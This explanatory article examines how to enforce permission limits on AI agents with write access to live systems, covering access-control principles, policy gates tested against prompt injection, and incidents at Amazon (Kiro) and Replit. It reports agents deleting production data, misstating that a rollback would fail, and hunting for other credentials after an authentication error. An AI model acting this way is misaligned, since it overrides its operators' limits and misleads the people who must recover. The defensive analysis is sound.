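# Enforcing permission limits on AI agents with write access to production systems

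## What it means to limit an agent that can change live systems

An AI agent is a language model with access to software tools, which it calls repeatedly until it finishes a task. Companies use agents to maintain databases, servers and the systems that release new software. This work requires write access, the right to create, change or delete data, software or settings as well as read them. Access control, the branch of computer security that determines who may do what to which resource, is decades older than these agents, and most of its vocabulary applies to them. But its assumption that somebody can know in advance what a program with a given set of rights will do applies less well. Zhou and Zhang (2026) point out in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* that a user typically gives an agent a goal and the agent chooses the operations, so permission for one way of reaching the goal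 does not necessarily cover another.

### A small company and its maintenance agent

A hypothetical company of about twenty people runs an online booking service. Its production system is the live one, where the production database holds customers' bookings and customers notice any error. Staff rehearse changes on a staging system, a near-copy filled with made-up data. Programmers store their code in a repository, and a deployment pipeline, a chain of automatic steps, tests finished changes and installs them on the live servers. Every night a job copies the production database to backup storage. All of this runs in one account with a cloud provider. Administrators use the account's control plane, a set of interfaces and settings, to create and delete databases and decide who has which rights.

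The maintenance agent does the routine work, under these rights:

| System | What the agent may do | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Staging database | Read, write, delete | Rehearsing changes |
| Production database | Read, write, delete | Applying rehearsed changes, clearing old records |
| Backups | Read, create, delete | Checking the nightly copies, removing expired ones |
| Code repository | Read, submit and merge changes | Fixing small faults |
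| Deployment pipeline | Start a deployment | Releasing the fixes |
| Control plane | Read settings, change none | Diagnosing faults |

Each right has a plain reason, but the combination is worrying because one agent can delete both the live data and the copies, as an agent did at the software company PocketOS. The table also omits that the pipeline runs under its own identity, which has wider rights than the agent's, and that some of the settings it installs, including permissions, are files in the repository.

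### From a proposed action to a changed database

Suppose an employee asks the agent to delete the test accounts left over from a trial on staging. The model receives the request and a description of the available tools. It responds with a tool call, a short piece of structured text that names a tool and the values to pass to it. Here the call contains a database command that deletes certain rows. Nothing in the database has changed yet. The harness, the software around the model, checks the call against whatever rules the company has set and runs it. The command reaches the database with a credential, such as a password, key or token, that proves an identity. The database checks the credential, looks up the rights attached to it, and either carries out the command or returns an error. The harness passes the result back to the model as text, and the model proposes its next call. *Systems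 Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) defines agentic computing by this loop.

The database performs two checks here that are easily confused. Authentication establishes who is asking, and authorisation establishes what that identity may do. The distinction was already standard in 1975, when Saltzer and Schroeder included both terms in the glossary of *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*. Services commonly attach rights to a role, a named bundle such as "maintenance", so that an administrator doesn't have to list them separately for every person and program. Many services also accept a token, a string that stands for an identity and a set of allowed uses (its scope), often with an expiry date. In the simplest arrangement, anyone who presents a valid token gets its rights.

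Neither check takes the task into account. Zhou and Zhang distinguish several things that people usually lump together as "permissions". In their usage, a permission is a rule that allows a specific operation. A grant is the part of the user's authority that passes to the agent for one task, under stated conditions. An approval is a person's explicit confirmation of a sensitive step. The booking company's database stores permissions, but the grant ("test accounts, last week's trial, staging only") exists only in the sentence the staff member typed. An agent that deletes every account on staging exceeds its grant without violating any permission.

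### What an access check has to be

The usual standard for such a check comes from a military study, *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972). The US Air Force needed people with different security clearances to share one computer, even though one of those legitimate users might be hostile, and it gave the problem to a panel. The panel based its proposal on the reference monitor, which compares every attempt by a program to reach data, a device or another program with a list of authorised uses. If the list is drawn as a grid, with users and programs down the side and resources along the top, the agent's table of rights is one row of it, turned on its side.

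Anderson attached three conditions:

- The mechanism must be tamper-proof, since a check that its subjects can alter protects nothing.
- Every access must go through it.
- It must be small enough for people to analyse and test completely, because otherwise nobody can know that it works correctly in all cases.

A database server comes close to meeting the first two requirements if it checks every command against a rights table that only the administrator can edit. The third is harder to meet because database servers are large programs.

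The study describes a Honeywell mainframe whose hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory. The operating system handled input and output for that program with that confinement switched off, so the check did not always run. Counting the operating system as part of the monitor would have fixed this but violated the size condition, because the operating system had between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions. Anderson concluded from the second condition that any program for which the check is suspended becomes part of the security apparatus and must itself meet the other conditions. At the booking company, this rule applies to the deployment pipeline. The agent can start the pipeline, and the pipeline can do things in production that the agent's own role does not allow, so it is part of the control over the agent even if nobody designed it that way.

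Anderson also stated that the concept assumes positive identification of every user at all times. Even a flawless monitor will admit an agent that presents someone else's credential.

These conditions don't specify how much the list should allow. Saltzer and Schroeder proposed the principle of least privilege, under which every program and user should work with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". Its main purpose, they wrote, is to limit the damage from an accident or error. For instance, an agent that only tests changes on staging needs no credential for production.

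An analyst can work out what access an ordinary program needs by reading its code, but an agent has no fixed code to read. Christodorescu and colleagues describe an agent told to post a comment on one numbered issue in a project tracker. It needs only to open that issue and write in the comment box. If the user then asks for a summary of the issue, the agent needs a different set of rights. Someone or something has to work out that set from a loosely worded sentence, perhaps with untrusted text already in the model's context. The booking company avoided this work by granting everything that any of the agent's jobs might require, which is why the table is so full.

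The right to change permissions needs the same scrutiny. Saltzer and Schroeder asked whether there is any way that a user called O'Hara could reach a certain file. To answer that, one must check whether O'Hara has access to the file, whether O'Hara may change who has access, and whether O'Hara may change who may change that. For the maintenance agent, the check starts with the last row of the table, which is reassuring, but must also cover the repository, where the permission files are.

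A confused deputy is a program that uses its own rights to serve somebody who lacks them. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) tells a story, which Hardy calls "nearly true", about a compiler at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. The compiler had permission to write in its own directory, which held its usage statistics and the billing file. A user asked the compiler for debugging output and gave the billing file's name as the destination. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission to write there, and the output overwrote the billing records.

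Hardy could find no faulty line in the compiler. The code was correct when written and became wrong when somebody added the licence. From then on the compiler had authority from two sources, the licence and the user's request, and could not specify which it was using for a given file. Hardy's remedy was to make a program present a specific right with each file it names, so that the user's request could have drawn only on the user's own rights. An agent can easily end up in the compiler's position. For example, a customer might type something that reads like an instruction into the notes field of a booking, and a maintenance agent clearing old records might then act on it with rights the customer never had.

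### Where the limit sits

A limit such as "never delete production data without asking" can be written into the agent's instructions, coded as a rule in the harness, or set in the database by not giving the agent permission to delete. These methods differ a good deal in strength.

A written instruction is the weakest kind of limit. Anthropic tells users in the documentation for its coding agent, Claude Code, that written instructions shape what the model tries to do but do not change what the harness allows. Christodorescu and colleagues explain that a model is a poor enforcer of its own limits because, even when trained or instructed never to do something, it obeys only with some probability, which varies with the input. If a monitor refuses correctly 99 per cent of the time, an attacker can search for the 1 per cent of cases where it fails. Nobody can prove that a language model will always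 refuse, so it fails Anderson's third condition.

A harness rule is ordinary program code, and the model's reasoning does not affect it. In Claude Code, a rule can refuse an action, hold it until a person answers, or let it run. The harness applies refusals first, so a broad refusal overrides a narrower permission. Rules about shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system) have limited coverage because they match the command's text. Anthropic warns that such a rule covers the form the model usually produces and is not a security boundary around the program. Anthropic also describes the default confinement to the project's folder as a permission prompt, and a command that the user approves can still write anywhere the user's account can.

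A person does not necessarily answer those prompts. Several subscription plans now route tool calls through a classifier, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026). The classifier is a second model that judges whether an action is destructive or out of bounds, so a limit in the harness may still depend on a model's judgement.

Operating system limits act on the running process. Anthropic's *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool* explains that the sandbox boundary holds no matter what the model chose to run, even if an allowed command does more than its name suggests. But if the sandbox cannot start, Claude Code by default shows a warning and runs commands without it. An administrator has to change a setting to make it refuse instead. According to the University of Vermont's IT pages, a control on one path also does not automatically cover another, since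 the sandbox governs shell commands while the harness rules govern the agent's built-in file-reading tool.

For the booking company's databases, a sandbox controls only whether the agent can open a connection. Once the agent is connected, the permissions of its database role determine what it can do. If the role lacks the right to delete, the database rejects delete commands sent through any tool, script or harness. This makes role permissions the strongest available limit, provided that the agent cannot edit the role or obtain another one.

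UT Austin's course slides, *Permissions and sandboxing*, reduce the configuration of any agent to two questions: what can it touch, and when must it ask? A company that has answered only the second has an approval procedure but no limit on what the agent can touch.

### How an agent comes to do harm

An agent may send the database the same deletion command for different reasons. One is an honest mistake, where the agent does what someone asked but has a fact wrong. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives the example of an agent that mistakes a shared resource for a test one. It also describes a case from the company's internal incident log in which a user said "cancel my job" and the agent tried to delete the job with the most similar name, though it could have belonged to someone else. The maintenance agent would make this sort of mistake if it deleted the "test accounts"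 while connected to production.

Another cause is prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in a file, web page or tool result for an agent to read, as with the note in the booking.

Uninstructed actions are those that neither the operator nor an attacker told the agent to take. In one of Anthropic's cases, an agent met an authentication error partway through a task and, without asking, began searching for other credentials it could use. In another, an agent tried to run migrations (changes to a database's structure) against a production database. Anthropic calls this behaviour overeager, meaning that the agent is trying to help but goes further than the user would approve. It lists separately models that pursue goals of their own, which it said at the time it did not see in practice. Both count as uninstructed here because an access check can't detect motive. It can also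 be hard to tell an uninstructed action from a mistake. When a user asked for a clean-up of old branches (parallel versions of the code) and the agent issued a command to delete the copies on the shared server, it may have misread the request or overreached.

The cause of the damage still matters when designing the limits. The software developer Simon Willison separates agents that do damage by accident, such as clearing a production database, from agents that follow instructions smuggled in by an attacker, and he worries more about the second kind. An attacker has every reason to look for gaps in an agent's limits, unlike an agent that is simply making a mistake. Anderson noticed the same difference in the commercial computers of his day. Their makers had built controls to contain accidents, and every deliberate attempt he knew of to defeat those controls had succeeded. Uninstructed actions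 fall between the two cases, because no attacker is behind them but an agent trying to finish its task may keep trying after a refusal.

People disagree about whether the booking company can rely on permissions to keep its agent within bounds, since the agent works through some of the same interfaces that set those permissions. Some think permissions are enough if administrators configure them correctly, which is how Amazon explained an outage at its cloud business involving its coding agent Kiro. Others think no list of rights can capture what a task calls for, so the model's judgement and human approval are also needed. Some accept that any permission system will sometimes fail, and would back it up with independent layers that share no credential, administrator, software or settings with it. Others would not give the agent standing write access to production, and would grant such rights,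 if at all, for one task at a time.

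## The view that correctly configured permissions are enough

The case for relying on permissions starts with the check running outside the model. A database looks up a role's rights without using anything the model has read or concluded, so the same request under the same rules always gets the same answer. An administrator can therefore find out whether the agent can delete production bookings by reading a finite set of rules, without predicting the agent's behavior.

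The check doesn't depend on the agent's motive, so it covers mistaken, hijacked and overeager agents alike. *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary* (Millstone, Akidau and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that lets the agent propose any call it can express. Its guarantees don't depend on distinguishing attacks from model failures or ordinary work. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) also makes no assumptions about the model's reasoning.

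If such a check lets damage through, either a rule allowed something it should have refused, or the action took a route that never reached the check. People who hold this view count both as configuration failures, which an engineer can fix permanently once they are found, unlike a model's occasional lapses.

### How a cloud provider decides a request

Suppose the booking company runs on Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business. Every request to AWS comes from an identity and names an action and usually a resource, and several kinds of policy can apply to it:

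- An identity-based policy lists what a user or role may do.
- A permissions boundary caps what identity-based policies can give that user or role.
- A service control policy sets a similar cap for the accounts in an organisation, which is AWS's term for a group of accounts under common management.

None of the caps grants anything by itself. Under AWS's *Policy evaluation logic*, an explicit refusal in any of these policies overrides a permission in the others. If nothing refuses the request, every policy that applies must allow it. Let I, B and O be the sets of actions that the identity's policy, its boundary and the organisation's policy allow, and D the set that at least one of them explicitly refuses. Then:

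permitted actions = (I ∩ B ∩ O) − D

If any one of the three does not list an action, that action falls outside the intersection and AWS refuses it, even without a rule against it (an implicit deny). Organisations can also use a resource control policy to cap what anyone may do to a resource, and AWS adds that policy to the intersection.

The maintenance agent might find the backup storage nearly full and ask to delete last night's copy. Its role and its boundary both allow it to read, create and delete backups. The organisation's policy allows everything except deleting a copy labelled "keep". The nightly job puts that label on each new copy and removes it after thirty days. AWS therefore rejects the request, because the policy's explicit refusal overrides the other two permissions. The table compares this with other requests the agent might make.

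| The agent asks to | Role's policy | Boundary | Organisation's policy | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete last night's copy | Allows | Allows | Refuses | Refused |
| Delete a two-month-old copy | Allows | Allows | Allows | Allowed |
| Add rights to its own role | Not listed | Not listed | Allows | Refused |
| Add rights to its own role, after an administrator has carelessly given the role every right | Allows | Not listed | Allows | Refused |

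The last row best shows the value of this arrangement, because the boundary prevented an administrator's serious error from causing harm. This works only while the agent cannot remove the boundary or edit the "keep" labels.

The formula also has an exception. A resource such as a storage area can have its own policy naming who may use it, and within one account that policy can normally grant access that the identity's own policy doesn't mention. If it grants access directly to the user or role session making the request, then according to AWS the boundary doesn't block the request merely by omitting the action (an implicit deny). An explicit deny in the boundary still blocks it. So an administrator who concludes that the agent can't perform an action because the boundary omits it may be wrong. The check is deterministic, but predicting its result requires reading every policy that applies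 to the request.

AWS also can't check the reason for deleting the two-month-old copy, which would be right during a clean-up but wrong if someone were about to restore data from it. Several research groups have tried to make the rules account for the agent's task without having a model make the decision. They build policy gates, programs outside the model that allow, refuse or hold each proposed action according to written rules.

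### Rules for one task

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a gate that gives every task its own rules. Each rule is a condition on a tool's name and the values passed to it. For the request to clear old test accounts, a rule could allow the delete tool only when the database is "staging" and the table is "accounts". The gate applies prohibitions before permissions and blocks any call that matches no rule.

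Since nobody could write such rules by hand for every request, a language model drafts them from the user's task. It may also propose changes after the agent has read something new, and this is where an attacker could get in. A planted line in a support ticket might persuade the drafting model that the task also covers the production database. Progent therefore passes each proposed change to an SMT solver, a program that decides whether a logical formula can be true. If A(P) is the set of tool calls that the current rules allow and A(P′) the set under the proposed ones, the solver checks whether

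A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

holds. If it does, the change only removes rights and takes effect at once. Otherwise some call exists that the new rules would allow and the old ones would not, so the change needs approval. Between approvals the agent's rights can shrink but never grow, however badly the drafting model has been fooled.

The threat model assumes an honest user and an attacker who controls anything a tool returns but can't alter the model or its system prompt. Shi and colleagues tested the gate on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which text is planted to divert an agent from banking, messaging, travel and office tasks. Attacks succeeded 39.9 per cent of the time without the gate and 1.0 per cent with it. On a second benchmark, ASB, the rate fell from 70.3 to 3.9 per cent. The agent completed about as much legitimate work with the gate as without it.

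These low attack rates show how well a model (GPT-4o) drafted the rules, not how much protection the solver provided, because Shi and colleagues had every expansion approved automatically in the main tests to imitate a careless user. The initial rules alone, written before the agent had read anything untrusted, cut the AgentDojo rate to 2.5 per cent. When a person reviewed the initial rules and every expansion, no attack succeeded. The reviewer had few expansions to consider, since they made up only 6 per cent of updates.

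Progent offers mixed support for the view that permissions are enough. The check is deterministic, but a model wrote the configuration from a sentence that may have been vague. Shi and colleagues also exclude attacks that stay within the rights a task needs. Progent can't stop an agent that has the right to delete staging accounts from deleting the wrong ones.

### Rules about what came before

Whether an action is acceptable often depends on what preceded it. The booking company would like to refuse any deployment that nobody has approved, and no rule about the deployment call alone can express that. FORGE, the gate that Palumbo and colleagues built, keeps a graph of messages, tool calls and results, with an edge wherever one event may have influenced another. Its rules are in Datalog, a logic language that derives new facts from recorded ones. The deployment rule could read:

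Deny(a) :- Deployment(a), not HasApproval(a).

This rule refuses action *a* if *a* is a deployment and the record holds no approval for it. Rules can also be recursive. For example, an event counts as tainted if it is untrusted input or depends on another tainted event, so the label follows information through any number of steps. A derived refusal overrides a derived permission, as at AWS. Palumbo and colleagues also connected FORGE to a coding assistant, Copilot Chat, and used FORGE to block the agent from pushing code until security scans had covered every recent edit.

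FORGE treats the model, outside content and other agents as possibly hostile. Its guarantee holds only if the monitor intercepts every relevant action before it takes effect and the recorded facts are true. It does not protect against actions that bypass the instrumented tools and network libraries.

Rules that match the job seem to hinder useful work very little, but general rules against contamination block a lot of it. On AgentDojo, Palumbo and colleagues added FORGE to an agent that already received repeated reminders of the user's request. Successful attacks fell from 14.1 to 0.9 per cent, but the share of ordinary tasks completed also fell, from 83.7 to 62.5 per cent. A stricter policy on the same engine reduced attacks to 0.6 per cent and completion to 33.2 per cent. On a customer-service benchmark where success required following an airline's rules, completion rose with FORGE from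 74.7 to 81.5 per cent. Refusals came with an explanation, which let the agent correct itself. In another test, a group of agents researching drug side effects made 40 unauthorised queries in 15 runs without the gate and none with it, and every answer was correct either way.

SEAgent also follows information along a graph, but its rules are based on labels. It applies mandatory access control, in which the system's fixed labels determine who may do what and individual users can't loosen them at will. In *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems*, Ji, Wu and colleagues (2026) label every tool by what it acts on, whether it reads, writes or executes, how sensitive it is, how private its results are, and whether those results are trustworthy. One policy blocks any path from an unfiltered outside source to a write of moderate or high sensitivity. An administrator who adds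 a tool has to label it but not rewrite the rules.

No attack succeeded against SEAgent on two benchmarks, AgentDojo and InjecAgent. On AgentDojo, attacks on the unprotected agent succeeded in 39 per cent of cases. In a separate test of ordinary tasks, SEAgent raised two false alarms, both after the agent had consulted Wikipedia. Accuracy fell from 79 to 71 per cent on tasks that needed two tools, but rose slightly on simpler and more complex tasks. With SEAgent's own memory module switched on, average accuracy was 68 per cent, compared with 73 per cent for the unprotected agent.

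Ji and colleagues achieved the perfect security score under the assumption that agents exceed their rights only when hostile input prompts them to, which excludes uninstructed actions. The engine also allows any action that matches no policy. Suppose the maintenance agent, having read only trusted internal data, meets an error and decides on its own to delete and rebuild a production table. None of the policies in the evaluation would apply, so the engine would allow the deletion. A company could add a rule against this, but only if someone had thought of it. Ji and colleagues don't claim that their policies are exhaustive, and they expect users to extend them.

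### Controlling both directions of an exchange

Millstone and colleagues at the data company Redpanda put the gate in a proxy between the agent and the service it uses, which they call out-of-band policy enforcement. The backend credential stays behind the proxy, and the platform tells the proxy which agent is calling, so the agent can't claim another identity in the text of its request. The data owner writes a policy that sets the most any agent may do. Whoever builds an agent can add a second policy, which can only narrow the first. This works like a permissions boundary, applied to individual records and fields.

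The proxy can permit a call, refuse it, or hold it for a decision made outside the agent. It can also change a permitted call, for example by restricting a search to one project. The proxy removes records and fields from the response, or masks values, before the model sees it.

The test used 71 tasks on mock versions of Jira, an issue tracker, and ServiceNow, a system for managing IT support, with four models and 3,621 trials. A trial failed if protected data reached the model, if a protected value appeared in the answer, or if a forbidden change went through. Agents with only six written data-handling rules failed in 57.6 per cent of trials, while agents with the same rules plus the proxy failed in 0.2 per cent. When Millstone and colleagues gave each family of scenarios equal weight, the reduction was 41.2 percentage points, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 27.7 to 54.9. Forbidden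 changes, the failures most relevant to write access, occurred in 8.1 per cent of trials with no rules, 5.5 per cent with written rules and none with the proxy added. Written rules made agents less likely to reveal protected values in their final answers, but did much less to prevent forbidden actions.

The share of requested work judged complete fell from 79.1 to 60.9 per cent. Part of that drop was intended, because the policy was supposed to refuse or hold twelve of the tasks, and none of these counted as complete. Only five tasks were supposed to pass untouched, which is too few to show how often the proxy would obstruct normal work.

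The proxy can't stop a model from inferring what it wasn't shown. In four answers, agents gave a protected address that the proxy had withheld, having worked it out from information they were allowed to see. A more serious gap for the booking company is that Millstone and colleagues didn't evaluate production write controls or lasting human approvals. None of the four groups reports results for an agent that administers live databases or a cloud account, so the numbers are good evidence about planted instructions and leaked data but weaker evidence about maintenance work.

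### What the agent must be unable to change

All four designs need some part of the system to stay out of the agent's reach.

| Gate | What may be hostile or wrong | What the agent or attacker cannot change, by assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Progent | Anything a tool returns; the user is honest | The model and its system prompt; the rules, except through the solver and an approver |
| FORGE | The model, outside content, other agents | The monitor, the event record, the policy and the state of the running process |
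| SEAgent | User requests, tool results, retrieved documents, third-party agents | The running system and, by implication, its labels and policies |
| Out-of-band enforcement | The task, returned text and the agent's own proposals | The policy, the agent's assigned identity and the route through the proxy |

Palumbo and colleagues are the most explicit about this, since they exclude any policy that authorises the agent to modify the policy itself. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) applies the same requirement to records, by having the harness keep active approvals and audit logs in a store that the agent can't modify. The booking company doesn't meet these conditions, because its agent can merge changes to the repository that holds the permission files. Someone who thinks permissions are enough would call that another configuration error that can be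 fixed.

### The Kiro outage

Amazon made almost exactly this argument about one of its own outages. In December 2025 a customer-facing AWS service went down after engineers let Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, make changes to a live system. The Financial Times reported the outage in February 2026, citing people familiar with the matter. They said that Kiro decided to delete and recreate an environment, and that the interruption lasted 13 hours. They also said that AWS treated such tools as extensions of the engineers who ran them and gave them the same permissions. Such a change would normally have needed a second person's approval, but this one did not. The newspaper's sources also described a second outage involving an Amazon AI tool.

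Amazon published a rebuttal blaming the interruption on user error, specifically misconfigured access controls. It said that the role had broader permissions than expected and that Kiro by default asks for authorisation before acting. It also said that any developer tool, or a person typing commands, could have caused the same problem, and called the involvement of AI a coincidence. Amazon disputed the scale as well, saying that only Cost Explorer, a service that shows customers what they are spending, had failed, and only in one of the company's 39 regions. It denied that a second event had affected AWS.

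The two accounts differ in tone, but in both, Kiro was involved and had rights it should not have had. They disagree on whether the agent's decision was part of the cause and whether there was a second outage. Amazon says it has since added safeguards, including staff training and mandatory peer review for production access. Its statement doesn't include the role's policy, so outsiders can't check which right was too broad or how the role came to have it.

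### Whether "user error" supports the view

Amazon is right in one respect, which is that access control could have prevented this outage without any improvement to the model. If either the role's policy or its permissions boundary had not allowed it to delete that environment, AWS would have refused the request, whatever Kiro had concluded. An engineer who ran the same command with the same role would have caused the same outage.

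But presumably the role looked acceptable to whoever set it up, and the known evidence that it was misconfigured is that something went wrong. If every harmful action that the rules allowed counts as proof of misconfiguration, the claim that correct permissions are enough can never be false. It also doesn't help an administrator, who needs to identify the faulty role before it causes harm. Deleting and recreating an environment is routine on staging and is sometimes the right repair in production, so a reviewer reading the policy might well have approved that permission. Automatic checks could also miss the problem, since Millstone and colleagues acknowledge that these find conflicting or ineffective rules but cannot tell whether the maximum grant is what the organisation intended.

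The role may have been adequate until an agent used it. People often hold more permissions than they use, and caution or habit keeps them from using the rest. An agent using the same credential has the same permissions but lacks those restraints. Hardy's compiler went wrong in a similar way, when its circumstances changed but its code stayed the same. If so, the role was misconfigured, but the error was giving an agent a role that suited a person, so the agent's involvement was not a coincidence.

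There is no good figure for how often people misconfigure permissions for cloud roles. The nearest evidence concerns the instruction files that developers write for agents. Shah and Kathrotia cite a study in which 84 to 96 per cent of the security rules in those files had no matching control in the harness, so nothing enforced limits that developers had already thought of and written down.

Narrowing the role would have been enough if its breadth were the only fault, but Amazon also made review by a second person mandatory. A defender of the view can reply that this review is a permission too, because the system withholds access until a colleague approves, just as Millstone and colleagues' proxy can hold a call. That is a fair description of the mechanism, but the outcome now depends on whether the colleague notices what is wrong, which an administrator cannot determine from the rules.

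The outage therefore supports the claim that a deterministic check would have worked, but it counts against the assumption that a company will have the right check in place. That assumption is safest for actions the agent never needs. The booking company can block every identity in its organisation from deleting recent backups, and it can write that rule without foreseeing any of the agent's tasks. It can't write a similar rule for clearing old records from the production database, because the agent needs permission to delete there and the harm would come from deleting the wrong rows.

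## The view that the model's judgement and human approval must do part of the work

People who hold this view point to jobs like clearing old records, for which the booking company couldn't write a rule. Someone or something must compare each deletion with what the employee asked for. That could be the model that proposes the deletion, a person who approves it, or a second model that reviews it.

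### One command, two requests

Suppose the agent proposes to delete every booking belonging to customer 4117. If the customer has closed the account and asked the company to erase the data, the command is right. If an employee asked the agent to cancel that customer's duplicate booking, the same command also deletes the genuine ones. The credential, table, rows and command text are identical in both cases.

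A fixed rule is a function f(a) of the proposed action a. The correct decision g(a, c) also depends on the context c, which includes the request. If

g(a, c₁) = allow and g(a, c₂) = refuse,

then f(a) is wrong in one of the two contexts, however carefully an administrator wrote it.

A defender of permissions can reply that rules can take context into account. For instance, the company could allow the deletion only when the customer's account has the status "closed". This works if somebody has recorded the relevant fact in a form that a program can check. Often the context is only a sentence that an employee typed. In Progent, a model turned such sentences into rules, which means the model makes the judgement earlier and can still get it wrong.

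*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) gives reasons to expect many such cases. Agents discover new sub-goals as they work, so nobody can list every permission they will need beforehand. Many decisions also depend on meaning. For example, whether an agent can safely delete all the temporary files in a project depends on how people on that project use them. Better models would help only up to a point, because some requests lack the necessary information. If an employee has a cut-off date in mind but writes only "remove the old bookings", a model can only guess the date or ask.

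This is a good argument that fixed rules can't decide every case, but it doesn't show that a model or a busy employee will decide the remaining cases well.

### Telling the model

Developers who use Claude Code can put standing instructions in a file called CLAUDE.md, which the model reads. These instructions can express conditions that would be hard to write as permissions, such as "ask before deleting anything a customer might still need".

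Commercial products rely quite heavily on the model's own compliance. Wang and colleagues compared 59 academic papers with 21 commercial agent systems, using public documentation up to April 2026. In the commercial systems they counted 14 policy layers, meaning mechanisms for which someone writes rules about the agent's behaviour. Five of the 14 depended on the model to follow the rules, including CLAUDE.md and the rules files of Cursor, a code editor. None of the 13 academic proposals did, and the most common academic choice was a separate program that applies the rules without consulting the model. The count doesn't measure how often the mechanisms fail, and a single product can have several layers, as Claude Code does.

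Wang and colleagues connect the difference to who writes the rules. Ordinary users write in plain language, which leaves enforcement to the model, while the stronger mechanisms require programming skills or administrator rights.

A file of plain-language rules also gives the developer no sign of which ones the harness could enforce. Yan (2026), in *When "Do Not" Is Not Deny*, examined 481 public CLAUDE.md files and used a model to pick out 870 security rules. Two security practitioners checked a sample. The great majority of the rules had no matching built-in control, as in the figure that Shah and Kathrotia cited. A developer can turn "never run npm publish" (a command that releases a software package) into a refusal in the harness, but "never put customer secrets in logs" has no equivalent, because something has to decide what counts as a secret.

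Yan's preprint has a single author, and its search method found only about two-thirds of the eligible rules when checked against complete files. Still, the result helps the case for judgement, because most of the rules that developers wrote went beyond what the product's settings could express. Some of those rules would need only a little extra code to enforce, such as a scanner for passwords.

Anthropic's *Configure auto mode* warns that a limit stated in conversation can also be lost when the software condenses earlier messages to save space. It recommends a permission rule for any limit that has to last.

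### A test of instructions alone

*Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (Jing, September 2026), a single-author preprint, tested how well an instruction works with no other control. The test was a baseline for a system with controls outside the model. Claude Opus 5, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GPT-6 Astra received the same instruction to require explicit approval before any dangerous action, and each judged 150 cases five times. Some cases were harmless file operations, some were openly dangerous, such as deleting protected files, and others disguised the danger.

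Of the 2,250 calls, 2,164 produced a readable decision. The models permitted the operation in 349 of the 447 decisions on openly dangerous cases, or 78.1 per cent.

For that figure, Jing counted "ask for approval" as permission, on the assumption that an agent working alone would grant its own request. This may be a fair way to assess an unattended agent, but a model that asked for approval had done what the instruction required. The 78.1 per cent is therefore closer to a worst case, in which a request for approval stops nothing, and doesn't measure how often the models disobeyed.

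The models also applied the instruction differently. GPT-6 Astra treated the words "please execute this" as authorisation and never refused outright. That reading would be sensible in some settings, so even a rule as plain as "get explicit approval" is open to interpretation. DeepSeek's model, by contrast, requested confirmation too often, doing so in 62.7 per cent of its calls on harmless cases.

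The low agreement between repeated runs is more worrying, and it doesn't depend on how anyone counts requests for approval. Depending on the model, all five answers to a case agreed in only 48.7 to 71.3 per cent of cases, even though Jing had set the temperature, which controls the randomness of a model's output, to zero. An administrator who sees an instruction work once has therefore learned little about whether it will work again. The models only gave verdicts and didn't carry out any actions, so these rates may not carry over to an agent in the middle of a real task.

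### Replit's code freeze

In July 2025, Replit's coding agent deleted a live database during a code freeze, a period in which nobody is supposed to change a production system. Jason Lemkin, founder of the software community SaaStr, was trying out the agent. Fortune, citing his posts, reported that it wiped data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. The agent also told Lemkin that a rollback would not work, but he recovered the data himself.

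When Lemkin questioned the agent, its explanation was that it had panicked and violated his instructions. This is weak evidence of the cause, since a model's account of its own behaviour can be wrong, and the agent's statement about the rollback was wrong.

The freeze was only an instruction, so the agent could still write to the production database. An enforced freeze would have removed that access until someone lifted the freeze. No one would have needed to judge whether a particular deletion was reasonable, because the freeze covered all deletions.

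Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, announced automatic separation of development and production databases, better rollback, and work on a planning-only mode in which users could discuss changes with the agent without risking live code. Separation and the planning mode limit what the agent can affect, and rollback helps with recovery, so none of them depends on the agent following instructions more faithfully. Wang and colleagues trace the deletion to an overly broad sandbox configuration that gave the agent write access to production during development work. Their diagnosis and Masad's remedies fit the view that permissions should have prevented the loss, at least for a limit as simple as a freeze.

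### Asking a person

With an approval prompt, the harness shows a person an action and waits for approval before running it. The model can't act on a misread instruction alone, and the person usually knows what the task was for. Wang and colleagues found this mechanism in 15 of the 21 commercial systems they studied. Its weakness is approval fatigue, in which people stop reading the prompts.

Anthropic first reported that Claude Code users accepted 93 per cent of permission prompts, and in August 2026 it put the figure at 97 per cent. A careful reviewer would also approve 97 prompts in a hundred if 97 were safe, and Anthropic says most prompts probably are, so a high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness. Users rejected 39 per cent of the plans Claude presented before starting work. They may read a plan more closely than a single command, but they may also reject a plan because they prefer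 a different approach.

In a more direct test, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research company for a coding study, without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, one approval prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after fifty or more prompts.

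The testers worked in an artificial environment with nothing of their own to lose, and Anthropic was comparing them with a product it sells. An employee who sees one prompt a week about the production database would probably do better. But the decline within sessions suggests that asking for approval more often makes each answer less useful, so a company can't make its agent safer just by requiring approval for every action.

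Tired users also change the settings. According to Anthropic, 62 per cent of Claude Code users had switched off permission checks at some point or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks off. Wang and colleagues call the result scope creep, in which each "always allow" widens the agent's permissions and hardly anyone narrows them again. Asking for approval can therefore weaken the permission limits it is supposed to supplement.

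### Asking a second model

Anthropic built auto mode to reduce this fatigue by having a classifier handle most approvals. *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), which was checked against a November release, lists it as the starting mode for interactive sessions on every plan. Sessions started from a script still begin with manual approval.

When the agent proposes an action in auto mode, the harness handles it in this order:

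1. It applies the written rules that refuse an action or require a person's answer. The classifier can't override them.
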